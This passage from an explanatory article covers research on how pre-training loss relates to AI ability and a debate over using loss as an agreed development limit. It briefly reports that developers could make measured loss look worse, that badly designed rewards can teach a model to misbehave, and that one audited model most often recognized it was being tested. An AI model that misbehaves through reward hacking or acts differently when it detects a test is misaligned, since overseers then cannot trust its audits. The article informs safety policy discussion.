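The constant b measures how much ability rises as loss falls. The last term shows that, among models with equal loss, scores rise by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 suggests that progress would continue at 52% of that pace if loss stopped falling (interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whichever kind of text Ivanov used.

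The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but it does not show what caused the improvement. The date stands for everything except loss that changed over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and training on the outputs of stronger models. Gains from training on those outputs would shrink if progress at the frontier slowed, but companies that could no longer lower their loss would probably put more effort into the other methods. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

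### Using loss to set limits

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. By 机器之心's account, Kaplan also argued that developers could easily make their measured loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. A limit might also push them toward smaller base models with more intensive reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. As preliminary evidence, Kaplan cited misalignment scores from automated audits, which fell from 3.19 for the small Claude Haiku 5.5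 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was in a test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on loss despite similar concerns. They warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so abilities could jump once a company broke the limit or regulators relaxed it.
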